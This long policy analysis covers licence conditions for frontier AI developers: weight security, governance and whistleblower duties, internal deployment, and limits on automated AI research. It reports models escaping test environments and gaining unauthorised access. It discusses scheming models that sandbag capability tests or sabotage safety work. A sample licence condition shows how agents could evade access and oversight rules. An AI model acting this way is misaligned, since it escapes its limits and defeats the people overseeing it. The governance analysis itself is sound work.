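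Protecting algorithms may hinder research even more, because researchers make progress by sharing ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, giving each person only the information needed for their own work. The measures at the lower of their five levels resemble ordinary good practice. At the top two, a developer might need shielded rooms, vetting to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Complying could end much of the open discussion that made the developer's research productive.

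Security can also reduce outside scrutiny, since every auditor or academic with deep access adds to the risk of a leak. A duty to protect all weights would ban open release. The July text avoids that ban by covering only nonpublic weights.

### How much security the danger justifies

Suppose a measure would cut the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1%. The measure is worth up to $4 million a year if a theft would cause $100 million of damage, and up to $4 billion a year if it would cause $100 billion. An inspector can confirm that the measure is in place, and a penetration test gives some indication of the chance of theft, but estimating the damage requires finding out what the model can do.

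The company policies that METR compares in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* already require stronger weight security when evaluations show a model approaching a dangerous capability. A legislator could avoid relying on evaluations by requiring the same level of security from every developer above a spending threshold. Compliance would be easy to inspect, but developers would have to guard harmless models as closely as dangerous ones.

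RAND also mentions the option of applying strict measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has yet assessed. Evaluations could then only relax the requirements. A developer that avoided testing would keep the most expensive obligations, so it would lose the incentive to stay ignorant that Ball and Ramakrishnan feared. It would instead want reassuring results, which is a reason to have independent testers decide when to relax the rules.

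In the system for classified information, one official decides how much damage a document's disclosure would do and classifies it accordingly. The inspector who later examines the safe where it is kept doesn't have to repeat that judgement. A licensing authority could divide the work the same way, with specialists assigning each model a security level and ordinary security inspectors enforcing it.

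Evaluations may come too late for the most expensive security measures. RAND expects that developers could need years to redesign data centres and make the other changes required for the highest security levels. If a regulator waited until tests showed that a model needed such protection, the model would be exposed while the work was done. To avoid this, the regulator would have to order the work based on forecasts about models that don't yet exist.

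## Governance and personnel conditions: boards, risk officers, owners and staff

Strong security costs a developer money and slows its research, so it depends on managers who will accept both. Governance conditions therefore cover who may hold the top posts, who is responsible for which risk, who can stop a project and who owns the company. An inspector can check most of this from an organisation chart, a contract or meeting minutes. American law so far requires AI developers to do little more than describe their arrangements, while British financial regulation requires much more of financial firms.

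### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame because committees shared responsibility and nobody could show who had been in charge. Its 2013 report led to the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority run the regime.

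The regime lists posts at a bank that nobody may take without a regulator's approval, except as a short-term stand-in. They include the chief executive, the chief risk officer, the head of internal audit and the chairs of the board's risk and audit committees. The bank's application includes a statement of what the candidate will be accountable for. The bank also keeps a map of responsibilities across its whole management, so an official can see whether any area has nobody responsible for it.

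Both the bank and the regulator must be satisfied that the candidate is "fit and proper", which means honest, competent and financially sound. The bank checks criminal records and collects references covering the past six years. The regulator can interview the candidate, refuse the application, or approve it with conditions or for a limited time.

Senior managers can also be personally liable when their firm breaks a rule. The regulator must show that the firm broke the rule, that the manager held the post at the time and was responsible for the area where the breach occurred, and that the manager didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Penalties include fines and bans from the industry. Making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is a separate criminal offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

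In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system that didn't work properly, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for accepting a supplier's assurances that the system was ready without checking them well enough. The PRA could establish this from correspondence and board papers without running the software, but it acted only after the system had visibly failed.

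Below the senior managers, the firm itself must certify each year that staff in other sensitive jobs are fit and proper. One such job is approving the deployment of a trading algorithm, which resembles approving the release of an AI model. Certification identifies who is accountable for the decision, and separate rules require the firm to test the algorithm.

### The same duties at an AI developer

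The table shows how a legislator could turn seven duties of this kind into licence conditions, borrowing from finance where there is a precedent.

| Duty | What the developer files | Who reviews it | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief risk officer who reports to the board | The officer's name, responsibilities and reporting line | The regulator, whenever the post changes hands | Leaving the post vacant, or keeping the officer's reports from the board |
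| Internal audit | A yearly plan, and the findings | The board's audit committee, then the regulator | Hiding findings, or missing a deadline to act on them |
| Safety team able to halt work | The written power to halt, and a log of every halt and override | The regulator's examiners | Overriding the team outside the written procedure |
| Disclosure of owners | Everyone above a set share, with their voting rights | The regulator | A missing or false entry |
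| Approval of senior managers | References and a statement of responsibilities | The regulator, before the appointment | Letting someone do the job without approval |
| Vetting of key staff | A yearly certificate for each sensitive post | The company, with spot checks by the regulator | Giving access to someone without a certificate |
| Protection for employees who report problems | The reporting procedure, and a count of reports and outcomes | The board and the regulator | Retaliation, or a contract that forbids reporting |

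A chief risk officer needs to be able to report to the board without going through the chief executive. Federal Reserve rules already require this at large American banks, where the officer reports to both. At an AI developer, the officer could then tell directors that a release date left too little time for testing, even if the chief executive disagreed. Internal auditors check whether the risk officer's procedures work, so they should report to the board separately.

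OpenAI's nonprofit parent already has a safety and security committee that can stop the release of a model, under terms that the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured when the company restructured in October 2025. An inspector could confirm from the committee's minutes that it had received the test results, but could not judge whether it was right to let a release go ahead without knowing what the model could do.

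A board can also have less power in practice than on paper, so a regulator that reads only a company's charter may overestimate the board's control. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, as it was legally entitled to do. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

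Lists of shareholders can mislead readers about who controls a company. After the 2025 restructuring, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's new company and the nonprofit parent about 26%, but the nonprofit appoints the board. A useful filing would list rights to appoint directors or veto decisions as well as shares. Britain goes beyond disclosure for banks and requires investors to get approval before they acquire 10% or more of one.

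Requiring advance approval of managers would be the most intrusive of the seven duties. American bank regulators have a narrower power to object to new directors and senior executives at troubled banks. Congress could similarly limit advance approval to AI developers that have committed a serious breach.

### State laws and the FRONTIER Act

Under California's SB 53, a large developer's published framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the company departs from its framework or makes materially false statements about following it. The law doesn't require any particular officer, committee or team, so a company could comply with a framework that leaves every decision to the chief executive, as long as the chief executive makes those decisions.

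Ziosi and her colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act are similar. But New York's amended act also requires large developers to file information about their owners with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks.

The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act would create a federal version of this filing by requiring large developers to register with the Under Secretary for AI Security and disclose their main owners. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Under Secretary would keep a public registry of developers and receive their yearly audit reports, with copies going to the US attorney general and to state attorneys general who asked for them. But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's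 office in a single line of its definitions.

*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) would also require very large developers to let an IVO assess their "governance policies and practices". The IVO would determine whether these practices and the company's other precautions reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. It could confirm from documents that a risk committee met every month, but it would need evidence about the models to judge whether the committee's precautions were adequate.

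### Protection for employees who report problems

Employees may know about problems that don't appear in company filings. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take away departing employees' shares if they criticised the company, and OpenAI abandoned the practice. The following month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't protect them enough. Such laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried the employees didn't involve breaking the law.

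SB 53 protects employees who report a developer to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share each report with directors and officers in quarterly updates, excluding anyone the report accuses. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees.

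These protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who came across a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of legal violations. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects employees who report substantial dangers to public health or safety. Illinois has a similar general law.

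The whistleblower protections in the Great American AI Act, the federal draft of June 2026, would have covered all of an AI company's employees and independent contractors. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the Office of Representative Trahan, lists the remedies for retaliation, which include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and legal costs. But the draft would have protected only reports that a company had violated federal AI law, not reports of dangerous activity that broke no rule. The July text of the FRONTIER Act dropped the whistleblower section, although it let members of the public report incidents in confidence. Congress could protect everyone the June draft covered and also protect reports of dangers, as California does.

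A whistleblower rule is stronger if managers answer for it personally. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to set up controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator assesses them independently. An independent board committee receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

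According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they would introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

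The accord resembles a set of licence conditions, but there is no licence or regulator. It is voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and receive no findings for a year. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms similarly.

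Most of the accord's text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). The accord tells companies to "empower" the internal team but doesn't give the team the right to stop a release. A board committee also can't be fully independent where one person can replace the directors, as at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. The signatories accepted that putting the four layers into law might eventually make sense. Congress could do so by requiring each company to file the team's powers, the auditor's findings and the committee's minutes, and by setting a penalty for failing to act on them.

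### Developers' changes to their own commitments

Voluntary commitments are easy to change. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group ARI accuses all three leading developers of retreating from their safety promises, or finding ways around them, in the past two years. ARI doesn't describe the cases, but the public record largely supports the accusation.

Anthropic made the clearest change. In 2023 it promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0 of its policy, published in February 2026, replaced this with a much more conditional commitment to delay development. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that the science of evaluation was less clear than it had hoped. The new policy added regular public risk reports.

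OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

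In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and former staff told *Fortune* that the team had never received that much.

The case against Google is more open to dispute. Google had promised to publish safety information about its significant new models, but it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing a model card, a short document on the model's abilities and tests. Google said that the first version was experimental and that it had tested the model internally. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaching commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul, and Google denied the breach. Whether Google worked around its promise depends on whether an experimental version open to the public counts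 as a release.

A regulator could have investigated most of these cases without testing a model, by comparing two versions of a policy, checking a publication date or reading records of computer use. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is different, because on OpenAI's interpretation the answer depended on how autonomously the model could act.

SB 53 now requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Publicity may discourage some changes, but the law doesn't prevent a developer from weakening its framework. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes federal minimum standards that would rise over time and never reduce the margin of safety. Officials would draw on developers' own published commitments when raising the standards. A developer might then promise less to keep a voluntary precaution from becoming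 a permanent duty, although one that already took the precaution might welcome a rule that imposed it on competitors. ARI would still allow technical requirements to relax as safety science improved, but officials would need evidence about the models to decide whether the margin of safety had stayed the same.

### Paperwork and scapegoats

Critics expect governance duties to produce paperwork and a compliance officer to blame when something goes wrong. British experience gives them some support. Abarca was the only TSB executive regulators fined over the failed computer system. Managers who fear personal liability have a reason to document every decision, whether or not doing so makes anyone safer. In July 2025 the British government proposed to simplify the regime and halve its burden on firms.

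A risk officer may also have the title but little influence. Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, lost his job in 2004 after warning that the bank was selling too aggressively, and HBOS had to be rescued four years later.

Supporters can reply that the regime was designed to prevent scapegoating. The chief executive and the heads of business units have their own statements of responsibility, so they can't easily blame the compliance department for a failure. ARI would likewise have each developer name an officer responsible for its safety framework, but would add a standing team of government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Examiners who talk to staff every week are harder to satisfy with documents alone. Whether such rules reduce failures in practice has to be judged from evidence in finance and other industries.

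Personal liability would also encourage AI companies to write weaker frameworks unless legislators first set minimum standards. A British senior manager is liable for the firm's misconduct only if the firm has broken a rule, and "reasonable steps" has a meaning because banks have long experience managing credit and fraud. An AI executive held personally liable under SB 53 would answer mainly for departures from the company's own framework, so each extra promise in it would increase the executive's risk.

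### Licensing individual researchers

Some proposals would license the people who build AI as well as the companies. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor, argued in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* that AI engineers should need professional licences and face malpractice claims, as doctors do. A licensed engineer could cite a professional duty when refusing an unsafe instruction, and could lose their licence for following such an instruction.

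Engineering is a limited precedent for licensing staff at frontier AI developers. To become a licensed professional engineer in the United States, a candidate normally needs an accredited degree, about four years of experience and passing scores on two exams. The licence matters most for people who sign plans for buildings and public works. Most states exempt engineers who design products for their employer, as nearly all researchers at frontier developers do. The national examining body introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

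A licensing exam for researchers also needs an agreed body of knowledge. Structural engineers can calculate whether a beam will hold, but AI researchers have no comparable method for showing that a model is safe. Licensing every researcher would cover thousands of people whose work carries little risk, and could shut out capable newcomers and foreign scientists.

An AI regulator could license only the few people who approve large training runs, switch off safeguards or grant access to model weights. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly licenses the people who operate a reactor's controls, after a written exam, a practical test and a medical check, but not every physicist or engineer at the plant. A practical test for AI staff could simulate an emergency, such as an agent that has reached systems it was not supposed to enter, and check whether candidates know how to stop it and whom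 to call.

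## Rules for internal deployment and automated AI research

Even an AI agent that no customer has ever used may enter systems it was not supposed to. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected developers to keep more of their best models in-house over time, because a company that automates its own research can pull further ahead of competitors that lack the same tools.

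### Why rules tied to release miss internal use

When a developer releases a model, officials can learn about it without the developer's cooperation, because customers complain, academics probe the model and journalists write about it. A model that stays inside the company produces no such evidence. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes the resulting circular problem. To show that a law applies, a regulator needs to know how much compute went into a model and what the company does with it, but it can't demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

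Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill on AI risk evaluation would require developers of advanced AI to hand over code, training data and weights on request, but officials can't send a request to a company they haven't identified. The bill would also ban developers from deploying a model without taking part in the testing programme, but only when the model leaves their custody. A company could therefore break the law for years with a model it used only in-house, and officials would probably not find out unless a whistleblower told them.

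Placing the duty on the developer avoids this circularity. A regulator can find out from accounts and investors which companies spend billions on AI, then require each of them to list the models it is running. New York's RAISE Act does part of this by requiring large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew the registration every two years. But as Kwon and Casper point out, registration identifies the company, not the models it uses.

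Release also gives a regulator a date by which testing must be finished, and internal use often has no such date. Staff may try a model on a few problems, then come to rely on it, fine-tune it on the company's own code, connect it to other models and make variants of it. An assessment made in January could describe a very different system from the one in use by March. Rules for other dangerous work apply before a product is sold. Stix and colleagues found that the rules for biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides include requirements during research, such as risk evaluations and limits on who inside an organisation may have access.

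### Risks of internal deployment

The internal version of a model may be more dangerous than the public one. Companies often give researchers a "helpful-only" version, trained to comply with any request. Internal agents may also be able to read the company's code, change some of it and start training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do.

This matters most if a model is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developer intended. Stix and colleagues are particularly concerned about scheming, in which a model pursues such goals covertly. A scheming model might deliberately do badly on a test of weapons knowledge so that its developer adds fewer safeguards. If the developer then used it for AI research, it could sabotage safety work or shape its successor to share its goals.

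In 2025, the evidence for scheming came from controlled experiments, in which models schemed clumsily. The argument that scheming will get worse relies on the hypothesis of instrumental convergence. Under this hypothesis, systems with very different long-term goals may all come to seek more resources and freedom from interruption, because both would usually help them achieve those goals. Critics can reply that nobody knows whether training produces long-term goals. A regulator can limit what agents can access without settling this question, since the same limits also protect against hijacked agents and badly written instructions.

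Employees can misuse internal access too. Anyone who can edit a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every request, can change how the model behaves for everyone who uses it. In early 2025 somebody at xAI instructed Grok 3 to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users discovered the instruction because Grok was public, but nobody outside the company would have seen a similar one in an internal model.

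Automated research could also speed up AI progress. If each model helps to build a better one, each generation might arrive sooner than the last. Governments have been able to forecast progress roughly by watching public releases, but they would lose much of that warning if the fastest progress took place in models that nobody outside the developer had seen. Human researchers might also understand less and less of the code and training methods they were using. Whether progress accelerates depends on how much of the research AI can do, and on whether chip shortages and the time needed for experiments hold it back.

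Stix and colleagues also warn that a company could accumulate so much economic and political power out of public view that it might disrupt democratic institutions. This is the most speculative of their scenarios, and guarding against it can conflict with good security. A developer that lets only its chief executive and a few colleagues use its best model makes theft less likely, but also leaves fewer people who could notice and object if the executives misused the model.

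These recommendations are for companies, but a legislator could turn most of them into licence conditions. A developer would have to write down who may use each internal model and for what, form a board and a team to supervise internal deployment, and agree emergency plans with the government. Before internal use began, it would also have to give selected officials a document on the model's abilities and safeguards. An inspector could check the access rules, the supervisors and the plans from company records. The document on abilities would require model evaluations, and so would a further recommendation that developers test for scheming before internal use.

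### How far AI had automated AI research by late 2026

In 2024 AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. By October 2026 AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). But about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company reported no significant speed-up in its progress, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

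*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that a few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, gave a different impression, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The two accounts could both be true if AI is doing work that would otherwise have required many more researchers. The company would then depend on AI even though the overall pace stayed the same.

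Writers on recursive self-improvement may define it differently. The News International describes it as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Every leading developer now uses AI this way. A study of California's law by Ziosi and her colleagues uses the term for the point at which AI fully automates AI research, which no developer has reached. A statute that regulated "recursive self-improvement" without defining it could cover the whole industry or nobody, depending on which definition was applied.

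The success rates OpenAI reports for its AI agents vary widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents independently complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. OpenAI says that humans are still central to its work, although some researchers' coding agents cost up to $23,000 a day.

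Inventing a new method is harder still. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could independently match a training technique from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars of computing. The experiment covered only one technique, but it shows why a high share of AI-written code doesn't mean that AI is running the research.

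Developers intend to go further. Sam Altman has set OpenAI the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### The escapes of summer 2026

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts that in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in-house, the models broke out of the test environment and into some of Hugging Face's systems. No federal agency had advance visibility into the incident, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a press release from George Whitesides's office. Anthropic's three cases of unauthorised access by Claude models also began in a test environment. The coalition letter that ARI published in September accused AI companies of not being fully transparent about loss of control over unreleased models, and cited several whistleblowers' accounts.

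These escapes are strong evidence that developers' containment was inadequate, but weaker evidence of scheming. A model told to break into computers may break into the wrong ones without a hidden goal. The escape from OpenAI also happened while the company was testing its models, before any decision to deploy them. A licence condition that applied only once staff used a model for their jobs would have started too late, so it would need to cover test environments as well.

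OpenAI told the public and the European Union's AI Office about the July escape. LawAI contrasts this disclosure with assessments that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events. Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so a developer would probably have to report a similar escape within 72 hours if the model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train.

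### Internal-use duties in California, Europe and the FRONTIER Act

SB 53 covers internal use, even though it defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A large developer's framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The company must review its assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally". It must also send the state a confidential quarterly summary of its risk assessments for internal use. New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions.

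Kwon and Casper criticise both laws for leaving "extensively" undefined. A developer could call months of daily use by its research staff an extended trial. The developer also decides which changes to a model are substantial enough to disclose. The quarterly summary does not have to include test data or incident logs, and neither law gives officials a way to check it. Ziosi and her colleagues say California still has to respond to the challenges that fully automated AI research would create.

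The European Union's AI Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, but its definition of putting a system into service includes a company's "own use", so it is unclear how far the Act covers internal deployment. The code of practice for general-purpose AI reduces this uncertainty for the developers that sign it. They must assess serious risks throughout a model's life and run lighter evaluations when they change its training compute, the compute it uses to answer, or the tools and systems it can reach. Tying evaluations to these changes suits internal models better than a calendar deadline, because an agent could become more dangerous as soon as it gets new access.

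But each company sets its own level of acceptable risk and judges whether a change has undermined its earlier safety case. Twenty small changes might each seem immaterial and still add up to a large one. The code also requires a detailed report on a model only when the company places it on the market. For a model used only internally, officials mainly receive a general description of the company's safety process and reports of any serious incidents.

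The July text of the FRONTIER Act, since revised, would have opened developers' internal use of models to outside scrutiny. Large developers would have had to review their risk assessments before using a model internally and send a summary to the Under Secretary for AI Security every quarter, or on another schedule the Under Secretary accepted. For very large developers, the U.S. House of Representatives text applies all independent verification duties to internal use as well as release. The independent verification organization (IVO) would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months, or more often if it thought the risks required it.

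Developers would still not have had to publish their report on a model until they released it, and lending the model to a contractor mainly for development or evaluation wouldn't have counted as a release. The bill's definitions also cover only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A developer might argue that this excludes a model confined to its own laboratory, but the argument looks weak because other clauses explicitly mention internal use.

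In 2025 Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that most definitions of "deploy" could extend beyond public or commercial release. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act define the term narrowly and add separate duties for internal use. This approach is clearer, but internal models are subject only to the duties that drafters thought to add.

### Bills that would measure or slow automated research

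In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI development, but did not call for an immediate pause. More than 1,300 people signed, including chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether humans lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers would hold it back, by choice or because the law required it, if they saw warning signs.

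Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, responded to the statement with the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. The bill would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to track how well AI systems can develop their successors on their own. Federal pre-release evaluations would have to test for this ability. Evaluators could also request a developer's internal metrics, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review and the methods behind those estimates.

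The methods matter as much as the numbers, because Google DeepMind's 88% could be reassuring or alarming depending on whether "steering" a code change means designing it or typing one sentence. But the bill attaches the requests to testing agreements between developers and the government, so officials would learn little from it about a developer that had not signed one. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides mentions no penalty for refusing a request.

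ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) proposes a compulsory version. Covered developers would file confidential quarterly disclosures that use metrics an auditor could check and cover how humans oversee automated research. They would report material changes within four business days.

The Institute for Security and Technology found no agreed tests for some risks, including recursive self-improvement and loss of control. The federal blueprint it reviewed would leave CAISI to develop them with the companies it was measuring. The institute also notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still hadn't settled which incidents count. The lack of agreed tests is a serious problem for any rule based on what a model can do. It is less serious for rules based on company metrics, since an auditor can count approvals or hours of computing without such tests.

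The SAFE AI Act would go beyond measurement by letting the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. The outline, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released on 19 November 2026, also includes civil penalties and emergency powers over dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Developers would have to maintain meaningful human oversight, and government evaluators would work inside the companies. Officials would have to test models repeatedly to enforce a limit on capabilities, but they could use records to enforce a limit on an input such as computing power.

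If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, its 18-month delay would mean that most of its measures began in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

California may act sooner. On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that large developers would publish independently verifiable monthly figures on how they divide their compute among risk reduction, research and development, and serving customers. The bill would cap the compute used to build more capable systems and let the state's Office of Emergency Services delay or limit the internal deployment of models that automate AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports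 the bill because he thinks self-improving AI could be less than a year away. He says he would not have endorsed a similar bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively.

In August the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published a list of options for similar limits. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call their proposals in *How to pace the US frontier* tentative. The table lists what someone would have to check under each proposal.

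| Limit | What an auditor would check | Whether it needs model tests |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary pause on improving frontier models | For example, that all computing goes to running models for customers | No |
| Minimum shares of computing, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes | Computing records, and whether the safety work is really public | Only to adjust the shares over time |
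| A delay of perhaps nine months before a new model may do AI research | When each model finished training, and which models researchers use | No |
| A maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month | Whether the company's safety case supports its estimate | Yes |

The minimum shares in the second row leave only 5% of a company's computing power for everything else, including most of the work of building better models. Nobody can reliably separate safety research from research that makes models more capable, and other proposals don't solve this problem. Publication does, because a company has little reason to disguise valuable capability work as safety research if its competitors can read the results.

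The nine-month delay is the easiest of these limits to combine with a company licence, because it depends mainly on dates. Its weak point is the phrase "finished training". If a developer fine-tunes an old model every week, the regulator must decide whether the delay restarts each time. If it doesn't, the developer could use fine-tuning to give an old model much of a new one's ability.

### A sample condition on automated research

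Suppose a regulator wanted to keep humans in charge of AI research at Alder, the imaginary developer that spends $4 billion a year. It might write this condition into the company's licence:

1. AI systems may direct no more than 30% of the computing that Alder uses for research in any month.
2. A named employee must approve every change to training code, and every training run above 10^23 operations, before it takes effect.
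3. No AI system may hold access rights that would let it copy model weights, change its own permissions or switch off monitoring.

An inspector could check each clause from logs, without running a model. But Alder could satisfy every clause and still leave AI in charge of most of its research.

If agents choose how to use 45 of every 100 units of Alder's research computing, Alder is 15 points over the 30% limit. It could comply by relabeling as research another 50 units that it already uses to produce training data and test products. The agents would then direct 45 of 150 units, exactly 30%, although nobody's work would have changed. Alternatively, the agents could rank a thousand possible experiments and an employee could approve the top fifty with one click. The logs would then attribute those experiments to the employee. Even an accurate figure could mislead, because agents that use 5%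 of the computing for small experiments may determine the design of a training run that uses most of the rest.

The approval clause fails when there are too many changes to review carefully. If agents propose 4,000 code changes a day and Alder employs 20 reviewers, each reviewer has 200 changes to approve, or 2.4 minutes per change in an eight-hour day. Reviewers would probably use summaries of the changes written by the model that proposed them. An employee would still have signed off on every change. Alder could also avoid approval for a run of 3 × 10^23 operations by splitting it into four stages, each below the threshold.

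An agent that works through an employee's account needs no access rights of its own. It could also write a script that a program with wider permissions runs automatically overnight.

The regulator could fix some of this by defining the terms more carefully. An experiment would count as directed by AI if AI had generated the options, regardless of who chose among them. Linked training runs would count as one run. The regulator would also set a fixed list of activities that count as research, require a separate identity for every agent, and treat anything an agent's code can do as part of the agent's own access.

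The regulator could also test the reviewers by having an inspector secretly insert 20 faulty changes into the queue and count how many they rejected. If they caught only three, the company's human oversight would not be meaningful, even if reviewers had signed off every change. Officials could then enforce the SAFE AI Act's oversight duty without evaluating the model, though a developer might train its reviewers to recognise planted faults and little else.

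Even with a carefully drafted rule, the regulator would not know whether 30% is the right limit. A mediocre model could direct most of a company's experiments with little danger, while a capable and deceptive one could do great harm by directing 5% of them.

### Trade secrets and confidential reports

Developers have good reasons not to reveal how they use AI internally. A rival that learned which parts of its research Alder had automated with AI, and how much computing each part used, could copy the approach. Kwon and Casper accept that such secrets deserve protection, but point out that other industries already share confidential information with regulators. Nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies submit detailed trial plans before testing begins.

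The reports become harder to keep confidential as more offices receive them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to restrict them to staff who need to know. It also lets every state attorney general opt in to receive them, including the quarterly summaries on internal use, so dozens of offices could hold the same sensitive document. Congress could reduce the risk by letting state officials read the reports on a secure federal system instead of keeping copies.

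Secrecy also limits what the public can verify. Much of the evidence in METR's October assessment of Anthropic was redacted, so readers couldn't check its conclusion. A regulator could publish a few combined figures for all the developers, such as the share of code changes that no human reviewed, and keep each company's figures private. But with so few companies, each could subtract its own figure and make a fair guess about the others.

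### When internal deployment begins

Developers have to run a model to build it, so a rule that treated every run as internal deployment would cover all research. Companies could avoid a narrower rule by calling everything research. Kwon and Casper regard this as a real difficulty, not just careless drafting, because an agent that writes code for the next model is both doing useful work and taking part in development.

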